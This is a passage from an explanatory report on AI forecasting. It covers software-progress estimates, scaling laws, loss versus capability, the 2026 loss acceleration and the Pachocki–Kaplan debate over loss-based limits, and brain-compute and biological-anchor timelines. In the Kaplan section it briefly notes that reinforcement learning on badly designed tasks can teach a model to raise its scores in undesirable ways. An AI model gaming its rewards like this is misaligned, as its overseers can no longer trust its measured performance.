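Gundlach and colleagues didn't test training data, which may have contributed more than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of data and algorithms by training models with different combinations of published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The oldest combination was GPT-2's recipe with a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest was the recipe for OLMo 2, an open model, with a much larger collection filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text.

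They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying the two would suggest a 44-fold gain, but the combined gain was only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the ablation experiments, the separate gains overstate the combined effect.

This result may not hold for the largest models. A small model has little capacity to spare, so it benefits greatly from careful selection of its training data. A large model can absorb far more text, and strict filtering may leave it with too little. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The benefit of data selection may therefore shrink with scale, unlike the Transformer's advantage, which grows. Patel and Han also left out AI-generated text and material commissioned from experts,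 both of which leading developers use.

They also warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Many design changes let developers train on more chips, or for longer, without the run becoming unstable. These changes may barely show up as compute-equivalent gains in small models, but large training runs would fail without them. Software and hardware are hard to separate here too, because without this work developers could not have used all the chips they bought.

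### Distillation and catching up

Distillation means training one model to imitate another. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT model and took 3% as much compute to train, a gain of more than thirtyfold if BERT's own training is not counted. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took slightly more compute than training BERT alone. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the larger model's share, including when a large model writes training text for a smaller one.

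Distillation therefore makes it much cheaper to match an existing model, but it doesn't by itself let a developer surpass the best one. This is why software progress looks faster for developers who are catching up than for those at the frontier. Followers can learn from published methods and from the outputs of better models, and they know the goal is achievable. Catching up is also easier to measure, because measuring progress at the frontier requires knowing how well an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time.

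The highest estimates are for catching up. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracked the least compute needed to reach various scores on an index of ten tests between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold in an average weighted by Scher's own judgement. Rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The 30,000-fold figure came from a series that began with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less compute, by Scher's estimates. As with GPT-5 and Grok 4, this reflects a difference between two developers, not a week's progress.

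Scher checked the trend by comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. This corresponds to a reduction in training compute of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model uses more compute to run because it reasons at length before it answers, producing many more tokens. The extra inference compute offsets some of the saving in training compute.

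Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the Rosetta study, objected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had inflated the result, because both used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed them and found that the median stayed at 16-fold, while the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Shah accepted that the two models hadn't driven the result, but still thought the estimates were too high, because newer models are more likely to have trained for the kinds of test in the index and may even have seen some of the questions. But Shah agreed that threefold a year was too low for catching up. Shah and Scher made similar predictions for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025. Scher expected the compute needed to match it to fall 20-fold in a year, and Shah expected about 13-fold.

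### Post-training

Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, has brought some of the largest recent improvements, but it is the part researchers have measured least. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), reports that early reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, gained the equivalent of about ten times the training compute on hard science and mathematics tests. Earlier work found that individual post-training techniques usually gave gains of 5-fold to 30-fold. These figures describe single steps, and to get a yearly rate, researchers would need to know how much compute developers spent on post-training, which developers have published very little about.

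It is also not known how these gains change with scale. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, can't work until the model sometimes succeeds. Forethought therefore thinks it likely that such training helps large models more than small ones, but has found no conclusive evidence. If that is right, a developer without enough compute to train a capable base model gains little from the technique, even if the technique is well understood.

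### How fast is software improving now?

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Error of language models, by formula | 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains over LSTMs, extrapolated from small experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
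| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Patel and Han | Test scores of small models, better data included | 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined test scores, by formula | To 2025 | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Anson Ho | Best guess for all training, including post-training | February 2026 | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |

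Agreement between studies can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three well-known estimates that compute or cost halves every six to eight months. They are the 2024 study's figure for pretraining, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of how fast the cost of running models is falling. The essay argues that these declines have different causes, so the agreement doesn't confirm any of the estimates.

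Ho considers the evidence poor but still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, because quite different methods support this. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored much higher than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge after about the same amount of training compute, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Ho's central guess of tenfold is higher because it includes post-training.

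Ho also gives a reason to doubt that software improves tenfold every year. At that rate, the gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would be about a million-fold, even though their designs are broadly similar. Ho suggests that better data and gains that depend on scale explain much of the difference, but isn't sure they are large enough.

For pretraining alone, a rate of 2-fold to 3-fold a year fits both the experiments and the GPT-2 record. The total including post-training is probably higher, though tenfold is a guess. Rates for catching up shouldn't be used to forecast when someone will first build advanced AI, because much of the saving depends on a stronger model already existing. They are more useful for estimating how soon other developers could follow.

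Uncertainty about software progress matters more when compute is growing slowly. Suppose a forecaster expects some capability to arrive when effective compute has grown 1,000-fold, and treats software and compute as independent. Ho's interval then implies arrival in 1.3 to 3 years if compute grows fivefold a year, but 1.6 to 6.3 years if it grows only 1.5-fold a year, as it might after 2029.

### What would happen if compute stopped growing?

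If software progress depends on scale, a slowdown in hardware or investment would delay growth in effective compute by more than the usual calculation implies. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute would come about seven months later if chip price-performance stopped improving, and 1.7 years later if investment stopped growing. Those delays assume that software keeps improving threefold a year regardless. If the whole threefold gain instead came from applying existing methods at larger scale, the delays would grow to about 15 months and six and a half years.

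That is the extreme case, and some software progress clearly doesn't need larger training runs. The 700-fold gain in matching GPT-2 came from runs that used less and less compute. Patel and Han found gains of 1.57-fold a year at a fixed budget. Even at 10¹⁶ FLOP, tiny by today's standards, Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives about a 20-fold gain over roughly a decade. Ho adds that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which points to better data and post-training. But developers' total spending on compute was growing quickly at the time, so their progress doesn't show what they could achieve with a fixed supply.

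If capability depends on effective compute, better algorithms always help. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme form of scale-dependence:

capability = the lesser of (algorithm quality, training compute) × training compute

Here, better algorithms help only until their quality matches the available compute. After that, further improvements have no effect until someone builds a larger cluster.

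They also point out that the historical pattern may reflect what researchers were looking for. Developers expected to have much more compute each year, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked well at large scale and little reason to look for ways to get the most out of a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, developers' priorities would change, and they might find improvements that nobody has looked for yet. Academic laboratories, which have few chips, already do some of this work.

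A shortage of compute would still make some discoveries harder. In a small test, a scale-dependent method may look no better than the one it could replace, so researchers may drop it. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many software innovations look promising in small tests and then fail in large ones. Forethought notes that once compute is abundant, even a clumsy version of a strongly scale-dependent method beats its rivals, so researchers are more likely to notice it.

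It therefore seems reasonable to expect software progress to slow, but not stop, if training compute levels off. Nobody has measured how much it would slow. A forecast that assumes slower growth in compute should also include a case with slower software progress, instead of carrying over a rate from when training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year.

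## What does more compute buy in capability?

Forecasters estimate training compute, in FLOP, from chips, budgets and software improvements. They then have to work out what a model trained with that much compute could do. Researchers can predict fairly well how accurately such a model will predict text, but not which tasks it will be able to perform.

### The scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

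L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To calculate the loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then average the results. A model that always gave the correct next token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

The first term, 1.69, is the error that would remain even with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and doubling the number of parameters cuts it by 21%. The third is the extra error from limited data, and doubling the data cuts it by 18%.

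The table starts with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Each step increases compute tenfold, with model size and data growing in equal proportion, as the study recommends.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Error from model size | Error from data | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 | 0.072 |
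| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining loss above the floor. The last step therefore lowers the loss by half as much as the first, but uses 100 times as much extra compute. The lower rows are extrapolations, since the largest model used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. The formula also assumes that network design and data quality stay the same.

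A smaller fall in loss can be as useful as a larger one. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from grammar and common phrases, and a model learns those first. Much of the later improvement comes from harder tokens, such as the result of a calculation. These are rare, so predicting them better barely lowers the average loss, but it may matter a great deal to someone using the model.

### Which abilities appear at which loss?

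The formula does not link loss to ability. The best public record of how the two have moved together is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of OpenAI's base models on a sample of the company's own code that it keeps out of training.

Small drops in loss have accompanied gains in capability that few people would have predicted. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. Recent models have gone below 0.8, a level Pachocki associates with major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is standard,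 the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from 37% at GPT-3.5 to 47% at a loss of 0.76.

Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. According to the post, further transformative abilities will probably appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but Pachocki doesn't know what they will be. The record is therefore of limited use for predicting when a particular ability will arrive, even for someone who can predict the loss.

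Pachocki also lists four weaknesses of the measure. Developers train and test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses advances made outside pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the floor, the lowest achievable loss, for a given dataset, so progress will appear to slow as models approach it, even though each small gain may then mean a larger improvement in ability. The floor is uncertain even for the Chinchilla data, where Epoch AI researchers later refitted the formula and got 1.82 instead of 1.69.

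### Why did loss fall so fast in 2026?

OpenAI's loss has recently fallen faster, although a scaling law would predict slower progress as models improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in five or six months, instead of the roughly three years it would take at the old rate.

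OpenAI's record covers only 13 models, which is not many for estimating two slopes and the date of a break. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the break is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test dataset is small.

A change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens could have distorted the earlier part of the curve. GPT-4o uses a different tokeniser from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz is concerned that the figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokeniser packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, which could hide an improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The slow early rate would then be an underestimate. But the tokeniser changed in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

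The choice of test data is a more serious problem. Pachocki accepts that predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. If later models trained on a larger share of code, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text. Microsoft's results offer a partial check. Its MAI-2 base model, which uses the same tokeniser, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset. Microsoft describes this as close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Low scores are therefore not limited to OpenAI's models, but one outside model can't confirm the shape of the curve.

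If the acceleration is real, its cause determines whether it will last. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a similar but more detailed account, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then around March 2026 released the results of two years of research in one model, code-named Spud. According to the post, OpenAI by then had far more compute than it had been using for pretraining, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession.

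This explanation fits the chip shortage that held back very large training runs in 2025. It also implies that much of the fall was a one-time catch-up. Less than a year of data is too little to justify extending a rate of 0.156 a year far into the future, especially when the scaling law suggests the opposite.

### Kaplan's reply

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan led the 2020 research on scaling laws that the Chinchilla study later corrected. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it is a poor basis for a limit.

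Anthropic's curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, also falls over time. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each uses its own data and units.

Kaplan's main evidence compares loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates the index using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines scores on many tests into one number. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic has its own version with many internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The table gives both, and its OpenAI losses are those reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news article about Kaplan's reply.

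| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores about 15 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper one.

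Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit on loss. They could leave out training data that resembles the test. A limit might also push them towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to raise its score in undesirable ways if the tasks are badly designed. These are arguments against a limit, but they don't make loss less useful to a developer that measures it honestly. The comparison with test scores is a bigger problem for forecasters because it applies even if nobody cheats.

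### Compute that doesn't lower the loss

The models whose loss doesn't track their ability went through large-scale reinforcement learning. A checker scores the model's attempts at a task, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI measures loss on the base model, before this training, so the recorded loss doesn't reflect the improvement. Even if OpenAI measured loss afterwards, there would be little reason to expect it to be lower, because this training rewards finishing tasks rather than predicting what people wrote.

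Reinforcement learning can take much less compute than pretraining. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 10 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or 10¹¹ tokens. Generating them takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training on them takes 6, for a total of 8 × 10²² FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 100 times as much. The developer could then increase reinforcement learning tenfold and raise total training compute by only 8%, a change that a forecaster looking at the total would hardly notice.

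Reasoning models also use more compute each time they run. A model spends a roughly fixed amount of computation on each token, which may be too little to solve a hard problem in one step. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can do more computation and use its earlier results. A model that reasons for 100,000 tokens uses about 100 times as much inference compute as one that answers in 1,000. A model can't write out steps when its loss is being measured, because it must predict each token of someone else's text immediately.

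Developers can also run many attempts in parallel. If a model solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts and a checker can recognise a correct answer, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. This works well for computer-checked proofs and much less well for questions where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. It fails if the model's chance of success is practically zero, so parallel attempts, like reinforcement learning, depend on a strong base model.

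### GPT-5 and the faster rise in test scores

Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer. But OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and put more effort into reinforcement learning and reasoning. GPT-5 scored higher on Epoch AI's index, with 150 compared to 138 for GPT-4.5.

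Still, the compute for GPT-4.5 doesn't seem to have been wasted. The model scored higher than any earlier one that lacked reasoning training, and Mowshowitz notes that the much later GPT-5.5 has a similar loss. GPT-5.5 scores 159, which is 21 points more than GPT-4.5. Evidently, a base model about as good as GPT-4.5's could support much greater abilities once OpenAI had better ways to train and run it.

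Progress on tests sped up across the industry around the time reasoning models arrived. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score among models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year, while the highest among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with a sudden jump for reasoning models and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

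Those three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts at each and no outside tools. WeirdML may have too little early data to reveal a change, but the speed-up in the other measures could also be limited to fields like mathematics and programming. Because several things changed at once, the results can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning.

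The index and the loss record also show progress speeding up at different times. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI's loss hardly changed, while its score rose from 126 to 153. In the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, loss fell from about 0.9 to about 0.82, but the score rose by only 8 points, about the usual pace. In data from 1 September 2026, the index as a whole showed no second acceleration to match the fall in loss. Either better pretraining has added less capability than the fall in loss suggests, or the tests miss much of what it added. The burst of new mathematics in autumn 2026 favours the second explanation, since the tests in the index contain few problems that hard.

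### What training compute predicts now

Training compute predicts ability well when everything else stays the same. Meta trained its Llama 2 models in the same way on the same amount of data, so the 70-billion-parameter model took ten times as much compute as the 7-billion one. It scored 15 points higher on Epoch AI's index. In the Llama 3.1 generation, a model trained with about 50 times as much compute as another scored 14 points higher. Measurement error can hide the effect of smaller differences in compute. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored one point lower than the 13-billion one, well within the index's margin of error.

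Training compute can be a very poor predictor of capability across developers and years. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a thread in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, points out in the thread that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded it. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and scored 147. All seven 2026 Claude models in Epoch AI's September data score at least 152, so any trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP beat Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its training compute.

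Someone who knew only a model's training compute could therefore misjudge its ability by more than the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. For forecasts a year or two ahead, the trend in measured ability is a better guide than training compute. Training compute is more useful for judging how long that trend can last, because some recent gains came from increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning from a very low base. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase is expensive. Epoch AI researchers warned in 2025 that post-training compute could not keep growing at its pace at the time for much more than a year, as Transformer reported.

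*nostalgebraist's Shortform* describes a pattern that would fit such a one-time shift. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company has clearly had a second speedup. If both speedups came from reinforcement learning at scale, they are weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating, and further gains will depend more on how much total compute developers can afford.

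## Can the date be found by estimating how much compute human-level AI needs?

Scaling laws relate compute to prediction error, but they can't tell a forecaster how much compute human-level AI needs. For that number, forecasters have usually turned to the human brain, the one known example of human-level intelligence. They estimate how much computation the brain does, project how much people will be able to afford, and read off the year when the two figures meet:

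years to wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute affordable now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If human-level AI needed a million times more compute than anyone can afford today, and affordable compute doubled every year, the wait would be 20 years. If that estimate turned out to be 1,000 times too low, the wait would be 30 years. With tenfold growth a year, the same mistake would add only three years. The method can therefore work even with very rough guesses about the brain, as long as growth is fast and the forecaster gets the growth rate right.

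### Moravec and Kurzweil

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It uses the retina because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

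Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, analysed positions as fast as an ordinary computer would at 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that the best human player could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because no independent evidence supports that fraction.

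The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the brain estimate, and Moravec expected them to pass it within a decade. But he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what any person can do, so AI would not arrive until the hardware cost about $1,000. AI programs in 1998 ran at about 5 × 10⁸ instructions a second, almost 18 doublings below the brain estimate. Doubling every year, the pace of the late 1990s, would close the gap by 2016, and doubling every 18 months, the pace of the 1980s, would close it by 2024. Moravec predicted that home computers would match the brain before 2030.

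The hardware forecast has held up well. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations a second, almost exactly Moravec's number. This comparison makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because one general-purpose instruction can do more work than one operation on a specialised chip.

Moravec was wrong to assume that developers would wait for $1,000 machines. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on single training runs, because one trained model can serve millions of customers. He partly foresaw this, suggesting that factories might train robots' programs on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers and then copy the results. Such a supercomputer would run 10¹⁷ instructions a second. The chips that trained Meta's largest Llama 3 model together averaged about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

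Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and faster growth. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) records his forecast that $1,000 would buy this much computing by around 2020. Even at the end of 2025, $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of that. Kurzweil calculated that if his estimate for the brain were 1,000 times too low, his dates would be only about eight years later. That calculation assumed computing would keep improving faster than exponentially, which it hasn't.

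Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that judges couldn't tell it from a person. His better-known prediction is that a "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability, will come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his reasoning, which starts from an estimate that all human brains together do about 10²⁶ calculations a second. By the early 2030s, each year's new computers would match that, and by the mid-2040s they would exceed it a billionfold. AI Impacts could find no reason why the transformation should come then rather than when the new computers first matched human brains.

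The world is far behind this schedule. Even with 720 million H100-equivalents in 2030, the high end of the earlier projection, all the world's AI chips together could do only about 7 × 10²³ operations a second, less than a hundredth of 10²⁶. Yet many forecasters now consider 2029 a reasonable date for AI that can do most of what people do. Kurzweil expected the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its methods, but developers did not build today's models that way. If his date turns out to be right, it will not be because of his hardware trend or brain scanning.

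Others got similar dates from similar reasoning. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010 in a 1988 book, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Readers dispute the 2010 date, because the book seems to forecast brain-like power in a personal computer around 2028.

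### How fast is a brain?

In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a much more careful estimate, Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and a signal crosses each one about once a second or less, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If imitating the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The figure could be higher if processes inside each cell matter more than this assumes.

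Moravec's functional method starts with a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina or some of the visual system, and scales up the computing used to imitate it to the whole brain. The limit method starts with the brain's power use of about 20 watts, which would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second at the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing a bit can take. The communication method estimates how much information the brain's cells can send each other, which also gives some indication of how much computing they could usefully do.

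Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These figures differ by a factor of a million, but a single H100 chip already reaches the lower one, with a peak speed of almost exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The brain's speed can be used to estimate how much compute it takes to run a human-level mind that already exists, but not how much it takes to create one. Buying one H100 is therefore not enough to get human-level AI. A developer also has to find the right weights, whereas an adult brain has already been shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution and decades of learning.

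### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra (2020) therefore estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the algorithms of 2020. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, was also for Open Philanthropy. She didn't trust any one comparison with biology, so she used six, which she called anchors.

The lowest anchor is a human lifetime. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra set the median 1,000 times higher, partly because AI needs far more examples than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, was trained on 10,000 lifetimes' worth of practice.

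The highest anchor is the computation done by nervous systems over the whole of evolution since the first animals with nerve cells, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra took tiny worms called nematodes as the typical ancestor because they are so numerous. About 10²¹ animals, each doing 10⁴ FLOP/s, would do 10²⁵ FLOP every second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

Three of the other anchors assume an ordinary neural network of roughly brain size, and extrapolate its training needs from existing models:

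training compute = F × H × (number of training examples)

F is the computation the model does in one subjective second, the time it takes to do as much thinking as a person does in a second. Cotra took F to be about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience the model needs before it can learn whether it is doing well. H can be a single token when a model predicts text, but it could be years if the model can only be judged by how a business plan turns out.

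Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She split it into short, medium and long ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours (32,000 seconds) and about a year. At the medium range's median, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 32,000 seconds × about 10¹⁴ examples gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The genome anchor also uses long horizons, but assumes that the model has only as many parameters as human DNA has bytes, about 750 million. Evolution searched through compact sets of instructions for building brains, and perhaps researchers could too. Cotra doubted this because, by the same reasoning, a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, and nobody had built one.

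| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 10²⁷ because Cotra adjusted for the fact that no one had built transformative AI by 2020. If a training run the size of AlphaStar's, about 10²³ FLOP, could produce it, some company would probably have done so by then. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted amounts up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor and about 10% in the short-horizon one.

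Cotra describes the weights as personal judgements. She gave the most weight to the medium horizon because she thought researchers could break long tasks into shorter ones, or that skills learned on short tasks would partly carry over to long ones. She was more confident that the computation estimated by the evolution anchor would be enough. Training AlphaStar took less computation than all the world's animals do in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the jellyfish-like creatures that evolution started with. This suggests that evolution was a very inefficient use of computation.

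### How the anchors became a date

To turn the compute requirement into a date, the model starts from 2025, when it assumes that a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the most expensive training run costs $1 billion. From then on, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest run doubles about every two years until it reaches about 1% of the output of the largest economy, after which it can grow only as fast as that economy. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years.

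The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 blog essay *Biological Anchors*. According to Hadshar, a researcher who compared the report with other forecasts, Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040 in August 2022. Cotra had come to think that AI able to automate research would be transformative enough, and that it might not need training on long tasks.

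Critics noticed early that the range of dates was too narrow. Cotra used probability distributions for the compute required but a single number for each trend. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that the final distribution would be much wider if it also reflected uncertainty about the trends. The model might then do little to narrow down the date.

### Yudkowsky's objection

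Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for human-level AI.) The essay is an imaginary dialogue between Yudkowsky and forecasters from Moravec to Open Philanthropy, and in the subtitle he calls their method "The Trick That Never Works".

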